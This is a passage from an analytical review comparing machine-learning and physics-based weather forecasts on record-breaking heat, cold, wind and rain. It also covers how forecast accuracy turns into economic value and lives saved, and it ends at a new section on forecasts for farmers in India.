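Selecting days by their outcome can also produce a growing error like the one Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose the best possible forecast for a group of days is 35 degrees. It will be 4 degrees too low on the few days that reach 39, and 6 degrees too low on those that reach 41. The shortfall grows with the outcome even though no better single-number forecast exists. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that a growing shortfall is not by itself evidence of a ceiling.

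To address this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that count false alarms. They measured precision, the share of forecast records that came true, and recall, the share of actual records that a model had forecast. At equal recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for every type of record. They also compared errors in cases where both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, so selection by outcome cannot explain its advantage in these tests.

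Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that the comparison is not like for like, because HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather and keeps its sharp peaks, whereas a network trained on squared error smooths them out. They are right, but sharp peaks alone would not have been enough for HRES to do best in Zhang's test. The third row of the table is a sharp forecast whose hot days fall at random, and it does worse than the average on record days. To beat the average on those days, a sharp forecast has to either contain better information about which days will be hot or forecast heat too often.

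The physics-based model HRES seems to do well on record-breaking weather partly through skill and partly by predicting records too often. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study by the same researchers and Zhang. It covers heat, cold and wind records in 2022, and every model starts from the same analysis and is scored against the same analysis. Grading only the record cases favoured HRES. When the researchers gave every model the same statistical correction and counted all cases, HRES was best only at short lead times. The AI models' errors on extremes were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

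The main study by Biegert and colleagues applied the same statistical correction to the same three networks as Zhang's, for 2020. It measures how much can be learned about coming records from a forecast, even one that is too low. In the example, a forecaster who has noticed that 40 degrees follows one in five forecasts of 35.2 can still warn people of the risk. The correction turns each forecast into a set of probabilities, assuming that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of heat. The researchers then scored every day's forecast with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part beyond the old record. GraphCast beat HRES on records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time from one to ten days.

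This result shows what information the forecasts contain, but a weather service could not have issued the corrected forecasts, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year they used to test it. For a new year, the method can assign probabilities only to values in its fitting data, so, as they acknowledge, it would give any new record a chance of zero.

### Ensembles and the heat of 2022

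An ensemble avoids the choice between an average and a single sharp run. In the example, two of ten members could forecast 40 degrees and the other eight 34, which gives the correct 20% chance of a record. The Brier score grades such a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 on record days and 0.04 on the others, for an average of 0.16. Always forecasting no record scores worse, at 0.20, and always forecasting one scores 0.80, so exaggerating the chance of a record no longer improves the score.

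Wessel and colleagues used this score to evaluate forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They compared the IFS ensemble with two machine-learning ensembles, the operational version of GenCast and FGN (which Google calls WeatherNext 2). They also included a post-processed IFS ensemble, whose average and spread were corrected for each grid cell using forecasts for 2018 and 2019. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour of day, so an unusually warm night could set a record.

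| Ensemble | Brier score for records, compared with the raw IFS | Records above every member | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | – | 39 to 45% | 68 |
| IFS, post-processed | 14% better | 9 to 16% | 139 |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11 to 21% | about 105 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9 to 17% | 103 |

The Brier scores and the number of records forecast are for three days ahead. The missed records are from forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead. In the hottest 1% of conditions, the machine-learning ensembles' advantage shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

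When London set a temperature record on 19 July 2022, every member of the IFS ensembles from 36 and 12 hours before was too cool. GenCast still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the record. For Brussels on the same day, the machine-learning ensembles at first forecast too much heat and corrected this closer to the time, while the IFS was too cool throughout.

The most striking figure, the share of records above every member, also covers only days that broke a record, so an ensemble can lower it by being too wide or too hot. The post-processed IFS matched WeatherNext 2 on this measure while forecasting almost 40% more records than occurred. A statistical correction that takes little computing can therefore remove most of the IFS's misses, but it adds false alarms. The Brier score penalizes both, and the gap there between WeatherNext 2 and the post-processed IFS is about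 10 percentage points. This gap is the better estimate of what machine learning added to the forecasts that people receive.

Some of the records may have fallen within the range of the networks' training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. A temperature in 2022 could therefore break the record as of 2017 and still be lower than one in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021.

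### Cold, wind and records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues also studied 2022, but added cold and wind and tested four machine-learning ensembles: WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, and two research models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They scored both the probability and the severity of records with a CRPS limited to values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference, the four ensembles beat the IFS ensemble by 18 to 34% on heat and 34 to 41% on cold. At ten days, the gains were 2 to 10% on heat and 9 to 17% on cold.

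Three of the four models were 16 to 19% better than the IFS ensemble on wind at two days, and the small GenCast was 29% worse. The gains also shrank for the strongest winds. On winds far beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble ten days ahead, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every lead time.

To test whether the networks failed on weather further beyond the record, the researchers raised the threshold in steps of one standard deviation of the place's monthly extremes. If the hottest July reading varies by about 1.5 degrees from year to year and the record is 38 degrees, two steps beyond the record is 41. The networks' lead on heat grew with each step, from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% two steps beyond it.

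Most of the gain on heat came from days without a record, so this is weaker evidence against a soft ceiling than it seems. At two steps, the IFS ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, and the networks gained by raising fewer false alarms. Heat that extreme occurred in only 28 cases in the whole year, and in those cases WeatherNext 2's full forecast was 18% worse than that of the IFS. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, because people stop heeding warnings that are wrong too often, but they don't show that the networks forecast extraordinary heat well when it comes. The evidence is better for cold, where WeatherNext 2's average error score in the 203 most extreme cases was about half that of the IFS.

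The comparison may also be biased against the IFS. The old records come from ERA5, and the current IFS has a slightly different climate, so it can exceed an ERA5 record merely because it runs warmer at that location. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch might explain part of the networks' growing lead on heat.

### Two references, two sets of records

Whether a record was broken often depends on whether ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis is used. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The counts differ even more for wind records. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 in ERA5 and 338,235 in the operational analysis, whose finer grid may explain the difference.

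The choice of reference data can change which system ranks best on record-breaking weather, as it can on routine scores. The figures in Wessel's table use the operational analysis, on which Google fine-tuned both machine-learning ensembles. With ERA5 as the reference, those two ensembles were roughly level with the IFS ensemble on record heat. They did better on forecasts for noon GMT, but the IFS had the better Brier score on forecasts for midnight, which include the three-day forecasts behind the 24% figure. In 2020, by contrast, an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS when ERA5 was the reference, but was the worst system against the operational analysis.

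Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated Zhang's test on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all three networks beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat all three when it was the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had checked each system against its own reference, as is usual, and their one comparison on a common reference used the operational analysis, which favours HRES. The finding on wind is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on record winds whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

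Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets incorporate their readings. Wessel and colleagues tested the ensembles at 5,778 stations, judging records against each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than that of the raw IFS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. These figures are the most trustworthy evidence that machine-learning ensembles forecast record heat better, though the gains are smaller than the headline result. Half of the station records still exceeded every member of the machine-learning ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS.

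### What the published studies agree on

The review by Messori and colleagues reached a conclusion close to Zhang's in November 2026. They searched a database of published research on 30 October, found 646 different papers and kept 73 that compare machine-learning and physics-based forecasts of extremes. For extremes within the range of past weather, their table of results shows this pattern:

| Type of weather | Machine learning usually leads | Physics-based models usually lead |
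|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land areas at longer range |
| Strong wind | Average scores in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | High-resolution networks, location of the heaviest rain | Most extreme amounts, for single forecasts |
| Atmospheric rivers (bands of moist air) | Position, average moisture error | Size, strength and detection |
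| Hurricanes and typhoons | Track | Intensity |
| Two weeks ahead and beyond | The longest lead times | Cold waves and unusual events |

In most rows, the networks better predict where the weather occurs, while the physics-based models better predict how strong it is. Messori and colleagues found only a handful of papers on record-breaking events, of which Zhang's was by far the largest, and judged that physics-based models generally still forecast these events better.

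The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out preprints. Messori and colleagues write that they know of preprints with conflicting results on unprecedented weather and are waiting to see which ones journals accept. Excluding preprints keeps out weak work, but it also favours older models because the field changes within months. Almost all the review's studies of record-breaking weather tested networks that make a single forecast, and the October studies of ensembles came too late to be included. So the review is a reliable guide to the networks of 2022 and 2023 but contains little evidence on the ensembles that weather services use now. Messori and colleagues would not be surprised if the networks soon improved further.

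Case studies of single events give mixed results, and Zhang and colleagues note that the result often depends on the event. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally, but worse over the whole region and period. For the 2023 humid heatwave in South Asia, *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) reports that neural networks underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh. The networks did not forecast humidity near the ground, so the researchers had to use a substitute.

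In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and lowered the temperature by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, neural networks forecast its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved the front too slowly, but the networks did not reproduce its sharp edge. Messori and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned how fast such fronts usually move. This would have helped them forecast the front's timing, which was typical, but not its unusual temperature drop.

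### Records that happened somewhere else

Researchers can test whether a network can go beyond its examples by removing some of them, training it again and testing it on what they removed. Messori tried this in 2019 on the Lorenz system, three equations that model rising and sinking air. A network trained on all of the system's states reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed any part of the states from the training data, the network did very badly on that part.

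In a similar experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones, then tested it on real storms of Category 5, the highest class. As Messori and colleagues describe it, the model forecast these storms poorly. It had not learned from weaker storms how a storm becomes that strong. Zhang and colleagues cite the same experiment more hopefully, because FourCastNet improved substantially when its training data included the strong storms.

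Forecasts of Dubai's rain in April 2024 seem to contradict that experiment. The rainfall was about twice the region's maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues explain that similar storms had occurred in other parts of the world. A global network uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learns from a storm in one region can help it forecast a similar one elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation.

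The two findings are compatible if "unprecedented" can mean either new to one place or new to the whole training record. The Dubai rain was unprecedented for Dubai, while the altered network had been trained without Category 5 storms from anywhere in the world. The studies by Zhang, Wessel and Van Velthoven all count local records, and an unknown share of those are also unprecedented worldwide. A temperature of 41 degrees would be a record in London but is ordinary in Seville, though different weather produces it. Good scores on local records therefore show that networks can apply patterns learned in one place to another. They are weaker evidence of how well networks forecast weather that has occurred nowhere since 1979, which is the more worrying case as the climate warms.

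*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a different kind of network that generates rainfall maps. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods in their data from training, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017, and StormGen still generated storms longer and more intense than those in its training data. But they gave it the first hours of rain and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. A forecasting model gets no such instruction and has to predict an extreme storm from the state of the atmosphere.

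Zhang and colleagues suggest using physics-based climate models to generate extreme but plausible weather, such as heatwaves in a warmer world, and adding it to the training data. Messori and colleagues describe this idea as largely untested.

### Combining networks with physics

Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrid systems, which add machine learning to a physics-based model, often to correct its output. At the 2022 Winter Olympics near Beijing, where mountains make forecasting difficult, learned corrections to HRES reduced temperature errors by 48% and wind-speed errors by 29%. In ECMWF's 2025 contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, a team that corrected both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS came first for every variable and lead time, beating six weather centres and AIFS itself.

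Other hybrids use a network to forecast the large-scale weather, because networks are better at placing weather systems, and a physics-based model to fill in the detail, because it is better at predicting their strength. For the floods of July 2023 in northern China, researchers ran a regional physics-based model with Pangu-Weather supplying the conditions at its edges. Its forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when an American global physics-based model supplied those conditions. Canadian researchers made their national model's forecasts more accurate by steering its large-scale flow towards GraphCast's while keeping its own fine detail.

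Most of these studies compare a hybrid with uncorrected physics-based output, so the gain over the forecasts people already receive is smaller. Corrections learned from past weather can also mispredict records, as the false alarms of the post-processed IFS in 2022 show. Hybrids don't make physics-based models less necessary either. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling" (physics-based modelling), since networks still rely on its data. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep funding both kinds of model and run them in parallel.

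### Rain, gusts and storms in the newer ensembles

Rain is the largest gap in the evidence on records. Zhang and colleagues left it out because of ERA5's rainfall biases, Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, and Van Velthoven and colleagues tested only temperature and wind. Biegert and colleagues did include record rain, but only for networks that produce a single forecast. They also used ERA5's rain as the reference, on grid cells about 170 km wide, which average out most downpours. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) comes closer to what people experience. It compares 973 GraphCast forecasts with those of an American physics-based model with a 3 km grid, using rainfall measured at stations. Which model ranked higher depended on how far from a station forecast rain was still counted, and the study covers heavy rain rather than records.

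For wind, Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same coarse grid cells and two moments a day, so their results don't cover the short gusts that bring down trees and power lines.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested the newer ensembles on the tropical cyclones of 2025. FGN forecast the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both underestimated peak winds, but wind and pressure varied together in their forecasts almost as they do in the operational analysis, so the forecast storms had a realistic structure. The test included only storms that formed and reached hurricane strength, so it could not measure how often the models forecast storms that never formed.

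All the global tests on record-breaking weather cover 2018, 2020 or 2022, and ECMWF has since improved the IFS ensemble's resolution and accuracy. Neither of the October studies included the AIFS ensemble. Messori and colleagues recommend that future studies start every model from the same conditions, use station data as the reference and report records separately from ordinary extremes. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) provides a common framework for such comparisons.

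## What a more accurate forecast is worth in lives and money

Forecast scores measure errors in degrees, kilometres and knots, while premise 3, that the gains make people better off, is about money and lives. To connect the two, researchers can calculate what a hypothetical user would save by acting sensibly on each forecast, or they can look for the effects of forecast errors in records such as death certificates. The most detailed estimate of the second kind is that halving the errors in day-ahead temperature forecasts would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. Its data end in 2017, before weather agencies ran machine-learning models, and the gains from those models probably provide only a small part of that benefit.

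### The cost-loss model

Most calculations use the cost-loss model, which dates from the early 1950s and formalises the choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. The cost-loss ratio is the cost of protection divided by the possible loss.

A builder, for example, might decide each evening whether to cover a site against heavy rain. Covering it costs 20 dollars. Heavy rain falls on 100 days out of 1,000 and does 100 dollars of damage if the site is open. Without a forecast, covering the site every day costs 20 dollars a day, and never covering it costs an average of 10 dollars a day. A forecast therefore saves money only if it brings the average cost below 10 dollars a day.

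Suppose a forecast catches 80% of the rainy days and gives a false alarm on 5% of the dry days. Over 1,000 days, 100 of them rainy, it gives 80 correct warnings and 45 false alarms. The builder covers the site 125 times, for 2,500 dollars, and loses another 2,000 dollars on the 20 rainy days the forecast missed. The total is 4,500 dollars, or 4.50 a day. With a perfect forecast, the builder would still spend an average of 2 dollars a day to cover the site on the 100 rainy days.

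Relative economic value is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

relative value = (10 − 4.5) / (10 − 2) = 0.69

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one that is no better than knowing how often the event happens. Price and colleagues used this measure to compare GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble. The same forecast is worth much less to a second builder, whose protection costs 60 dollars:

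| Average cost per day | Protection costs 20 | Protection costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast, never protect | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast | 4.50 | 9.50 |
| Perfect forecast | 2 | 6 |
| Relative value | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The builder does better to ignore the forecast if covering the site costs more than 64 dollars, because of the false alarms, and to cover it every day if that costs less than about 2.30 dollars. The relative value is highest, at 0.75, when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which is 0.1 here.

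The formula assumes that everyone who would profit from protection can pay for it. The forecast is worth nothing to a builder who can't afford the 20 dollars.

The model also distinguishes the value of having a forecast from the value of improving it. If a new forecasting model cut both missed days and false alarms by 10%, the first builder's cost would fall from 4.50 to 4.25 dollars a day. The improvement would save 25 cents a day, on top of the 5.50 dollars the old forecast already saved.

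The builder's forecast gives only a yes or a no, whereas a probability lets each user choose when to act, so it helps people with a wider range of costs. Almeida and colleagues measured this for values in the top or bottom tenth for the place. One day ahead, their single forecast had economic value only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while their ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89.

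### Why the best model depends on the user

Models that make different kinds of mistakes suit different users. Suppose the builders can also get a second forecast that catches only 70% of rainy days but gives false alarms on only 2% of dry days. The builder with 20-dollar protection would pay 4.76 dollars a day with this forecast, slightly more than with the first. The builder with 60-dollar protection would pay 8.28 dollars instead of 9.50. The second forecast is better only for builders whose protection costs more than 27 dollars.

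Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's two forecasting systems in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*. In some southern European cities, the physics-based IFS predicted more of the extreme events and was worth more where protection was cheap, while the AI-based AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive. They conclude that the result depends on the place, the variable and the cost-loss ratio.

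In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) observe that most comparisons of AI and physics-based models measure only accuracy. They also added two effects that the basic model ignores. Missing several events in a row can do more damage than the same number of separate misses, and people stop trusting forecasts after repeated false alarms. The value of both systems depended heavily on how the researchers represented these effects, and the changes often led to different conclusions than accuracy alone would have suggested.

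The test was fairly narrow. It covered five-day forecasts of temperature and wind in Europe over one year from March 2024, according to the study's data files (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*). The researchers checked both systems against ERA5, which may favour AIFS. Nearly all the AIFS forecasts dated from before February 2025, when ECMWF put the model into service.

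Part of the difference in value may also disappear if a city sets a separate warning threshold for each system, based on its own costs. If AIFS tends to forecast heat a little too low, the city can issue its warning at 34 degrees instead of 35, which catches more hot days but also causes more false alarms. The result still makes it hard to convert a percentage gain in accuracy directly into money, because the more accurate model was worth less to some users.

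Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found something similar for ensembles. They compared the IFS ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen for three kinds of decision in Europe: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising wind power to the grid. They looked for existing examples of such decisions with the costs already specified but found none, so they devised plausible ones.

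In the frost task, an unprotected crop is a total loss if the temperature falls to a certain threshold or below, and safe if the night stays at least 3 degrees warmer than that. Between those two temperatures, the damage rises steadily as the night gets colder. Protecting a crop that didn't need it also has a cost. In the wind task, a producer promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig varied the threshold temperatures and penalties to represent different users, and calculated the choice with the lowest expected cost under each forecast.

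They then measured what the choices cost and how much that differed from the cost the user expected from the forecast. If a grower budgets 3 dollars a night based on a forecast and ends up paying 5, the gap is 2 dollars, which relative economic value does not count. The ranking of the two models changed even between similar tasks, and some differences showed up in the decisions but not in the usual scores. Because the costs are invented, the results don't show which model a real grower should use.

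This partly supports the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, which recommends combining several models with human expertise because the models rank differently depending on the sector and the measure.

### Sending out repair crews before a storm

An extra day or two of accurate forecasting could be worth a lot to power companies preparing for a big storm. They ask other companies for repair crews before it hits. Asking early gets them more crews, but they have to choose where to send them using a less accurate forecast. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, calculated the cost of choosing too early.

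Researchers used archived forecasts from GraphCast and FourCastNet to predict which of 2,491 US counties would have power cuts affecting at least 5% of homes. They trained their prediction model on data from 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024. For the 72 six-hour periods with the worst outages in 2024, they placed imaginary crews in the 10% of counties with the highest predicted risk and measured the share of outages that fell in those counties.

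Counties chosen one day ahead had 36% of the outages, compared with 32% for those chosen three days ahead and 24% for those chosen five days ahead. The drop between three and five days was statistically significant. Choosing counties by their past outages alone would have captured about 19%, and perfect foresight would have captured 89%. For Hurricane Helene, the share fell from 47.5% at three days to 18.7% at five days, where the model spread the crews out and missed most of the worst-hit counties.

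To put a price on the difference between three and five days, Golkar and colleagues multiplied four numbers:

1. Over the year, the three-day choice covered 72.5 million more customer-hours without power than the five-day choice.
2. At an average use of 1.2 kilowatts per customer, that is 87,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.
3. If crews on the spot shorten outages by 25%, they restore about 21,750 megawatt-hours.
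4. If customers value each megawatt-hour at 1,000 dollars, the benefit is 21.7 million dollars.

The third and fourth numbers are assumptions. If crews shorten outages by 10% and a megawatt-hour is worth 500 dollars, the benefit is 4.3 million dollars. At 50% and 5,000 dollars, it is 217 million dollars. The benefit varies fiftyfold with the same weather forecasts, and Golkar and colleagues treat the result as showing the scale of the effect.

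Their estimate measures the value of choosing crew locations three days ahead rather than five. It doesn't measure the value of AI, because they didn't test a physics-based model for comparison. As a rough guess, if a better model made five-day forecasts as good as today's four-day ones, and the loss from choosing earlier grew evenly with each day, companies that choose locations five days ahead would gain about half of the central estimate, or 11 million dollars a year. This assumes a year as stormy as 2024, when Beryl, Helene and Milton all hit the US mainland.

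The study also shows how more accurate predictions can fail to improve a decision. When Golkar and colleagues added data on soil, snow and tree cover, their one-day predictions of which counties would lose power improved by 17.5%. The share of outages in the chosen counties rose by only 2.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard score improves when a model ranks any counties better, but crews go only to the top tenth. The test covered only 72 periods from 18 separate weeks, so it could also have missed a modest real gain.

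The lack of gust forecasts limited the predictions more than errors in the wind forecasts did. Gusts bring down trees and lines, but GraphCast and FourCastNet don't forecast them. In a simplified test with wind data alone, replacing the forecast wind with the best estimate of the actual wind improved the predictions by about 15%, while adding gusts improved them by another third. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with temperature. Many networks forecast the weather at fixed moments, such as every six hours, and usually miss the coldest moment of the night, so a grower who takes the minimum from them will expect a slightly warmer night than the one that comes.

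### Deaths after forecasts that were too mild

Calculations of a forecast's value assume that people use it well. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, tested whether people's use of ordinary temperature forecasts affects how many die. They combined every death recorded in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts, county by county.

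Heat and cold kill people regardless of the forecast, so the economists had to separate the effect of forecast errors from the effect of the weather. They compared days in the same county and month that had about the same temperature but different forecast errors. Forecasters have already used everything they know, so whether a forecast is a degree too high or too low should be close to chance. The economists added up deaths over six days to avoid counting deaths that an error had hastened by only a day or two.

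Forecasts that were too mild led to more deaths. When the forecast 24-hour average was above 30°C, each degree by which it was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of the average daily death rate. When the forecast average was below freezing, each degree by which it was too warm added 0.013 deaths per 100,000, or about 0.5%. Forecasts that were too high in the heat or too low in the cold had no clear effect on deaths.

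More accurate forecasts save lives because a forecast one degree too cool causes more deaths than a forecast one degree too hot prevents. If the two numbers were equal, the errors would cancel out over a year and more accurate forecasts would save nobody. People seem to do too little when they expect a mild day, and preparing for heat that doesn't come seems to make them no safer.

The main objection is that hard-to-forecast weather might be dangerous for other reasons, such as humidity or storms. Shrader and colleagues added humidity, wind, air pollution and rain forecasts to the analysis, and the results barely changed. They also compared days within one degree of each other instead of five. On hot days, this weakened the effect of forecasts that were too cool and strengthened the effect of forecasts that were too hot, but the average effect stayed the same. The evidence that forecast errors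 increase deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that only forecasts milder than the actual weather do so. In freezing weather, the overall effect of errors on deaths was not statistically significant.

Other data show that people act on forecasts. On days with a forecast average above 30 degrees, each extra degree in the forecast reduced leisure by about 40 minutes and raised household electricity use by 0.14%, at the same actual temperature. Official heat warnings explain little of the effect on deaths, which suggests that everyday forecasts matter apart from the warnings.

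Shrader and colleagues then estimated how many deaths a year the country would avoid if the typical error were half as large:

| Forecast daily average | Days per year | Typical error | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | 35 | 1.40 °C | 116 |
| 0 to 15 °C | 136 | 1.23 °C | 790 |
| 15 to 30 °C | 188 | 1.03 °C | 1,291 |
| Above 30 °C | 6 | 0.91 °C | 46 |
| All days | 365 | 1.15 °C | 2,243 |

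The estimate of 2,243 lives saved a year has a standard error of 633, so the data are consistent with anything from about 1,000 to 3,500 lives. At 9.5 million dollars per life, the value US regulators use, 2,243 lives are worth about 21 billion dollars a year. Shrader and colleagues estimate the public's willingness to pay at only 2.1 billion, because it subtracts what people spend and give up to protect themselves. That is still about twice the annual budget of the National Weather Service.

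### From 2,200 lives to an estimate for AI

AIFS errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than those of the IFS. If a 50% reduction saves 2,200 lives a year, a 10% reduction would save 440, assuming that lives saved are proportional to the reduction in error.

The formula behind the estimate gives a somewhat higher number. Deaths rise with the variance of the errors, which is the square of their typical size. Halving the typical error cuts the variance by 75%, and a 10% reduction cuts it by 19%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So a 10% reduction would save 2,243 × 0.19 / 0.75, or about 570 lives. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 250 to 880.

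Both numbers are based on the assumption that the forecasts Americans see improve by as much as AIFS improves on the raw IFS, but the actual improvement is probably smaller. The National Weather Service's local offices already adjust model output for their areas, and Shrader and colleagues measured the errors of these adjusted forecasts. Such corrections tend to shrink the differences between models, as they did for wind in Kocsis and Baran's comparison and for record heat in 2022. The formula would give about 290 lives if half of a 10% gain remained in the official forecast, and about 120 if a fifth remained.

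The gains also come at longer lead times than this estimate covers, since it concerns forecasts for the next day. Moldovan and colleagues report that AIFS adds 12 to 24 hours of skill in the medium range, several days ahead. Longer-range forecasts affected deaths too, so this mismatch is less of a problem. Shrader and colleagues write that their results can represent forecasts between one and six days ahead, but that each added day of notice brings less benefit than the last.

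Another difficulty is that machine learning may not reduce the errors that cause the most deaths. More than 90% of the estimated benefit comes from days with average temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees, because those days are so common. The heatwaves that feature in comparisons of AI and physics-based models account for only 46 of the lives saved. Even in 2100, in a scenario with 2.5 to 3 degrees of global warming, days above 30 degrees would account for 143 of the 2,361 lives saved.

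The direction of the errors also matters. Networks trained on squared error smooth out extremes, so their forecasts tend to be too cool on the hottest days and too warm on the coldest. Shrader and colleagues linked those errors to deaths. A model could therefore have a 10% lower RMSE and still make more of these errors. Ensembles trained on the CRPS should have less of this problem.

Not everyone would gain equally from better forecasts. The estimate already reflects how Americans responded to forecasts from 2005 to 2017, including those who ignored them. The response was strongest among people aged 65 or over, and stronger among white Americans than among others. Shrader and colleagues think the racial difference could be because Americans who are not white have less access to forecasts, less trust in them or less freedom to act on them. A more accurate model would not remove these obstacles.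 The figures also do not apply to countries where fewer people have air conditioning or receive a local forecast.

The benefit may be larger than this estimate. People responded more to forecasts in counties where forecasts were usually accurate, so a lasting improvement might gradually persuade more people to rely on them. The estimate also covers only deaths that depend on temperature forecasts. It leaves out most of the benefit of better hurricane and flood forecasts, and all savings of money and property.

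How much credit AI deserves also depends on what would have happened without it. Between 2005 and 2017, the typical error of the official day-ahead forecast fell from 1.37 to 1.08 degrees without today's neural networks. At that pace, a further 10% improvement takes four to five years. If physics-based forecasts keep improving at the same rate and catch up, AI will have brought the benefit forward by those four to five years. If AI forecasts keep their lead, the benefit continues every year.

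A reasonable upper estimate is that the temperature forecasts of current models save a few hundred lives a year in the United States. The true figure could be close to zero if little of the gain in accuracy reaches the official forecast. Saving even a hundred lives a year would be a good return on the small cost of running the models.

### Outcomes after a model goes into service

None of the studies discussed here directly measures the benefit by comparing deaths or damage before and after a weather service began using a machine-learning model. Shrader and colleagues have no data from after such a change. Golkar and colleagues used AI forecasts, but no power company sent crews on the basis of their predictions. Olivetti and colleagues, and Raeth and Ludwig, calculated what ideal users would have saved. Rauba and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Salient, report leading scores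 for the economic value of their model GEM-2, but they too calculated these from past forecasts, not from customers' actual savings.

The wider research has the same weakness. *The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* (Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of forecast value and calls for more rigorous measurement to check the theoretical models. It finds that policy reports rely heavily on rough calculations, or take a value from an earlier report and adapt it to another country, sometimes repeatedly. A large benefit figure in a policy report may therefore come from a single old estimate.

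Simple counts of deaths won't show whether better forecasts save lives. About 2.6 million people a year died in the United States during Shrader's study, so even 570 fewer deaths a year would be a 0.02% change, far less than the difference between a mild and a severe flu season. The method in *Fatal Errors* could detect an effect of that size because it compares thousands of counties day by day. Shrader and colleagues wanted to find a lasting, more or less random change in forecast quality to see whether people change their habits when forecasts improve. The switch to machine-learning models might provide one if it improved official forecasts much more in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to people's health. Researchers have already run randomised trials that give forecasts to some farmers and not to others.

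## Forecasts for farmers in India and Africa

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to 38 million farmers, forecasting when the monsoon rains would reach them. Two machine-learning models supplied part of each forecast. Pichai cited this programme in New Delhi, and it is probably the largest attempt so far to get such forecasts to people who had no good ones before. Its organisers have measured how accurate the forecasts were, but not what farmers gained from them. The best evidence on gains comes from an earlier randomised trial in India of a forecast made without AI.

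### Why the start of the rains matters

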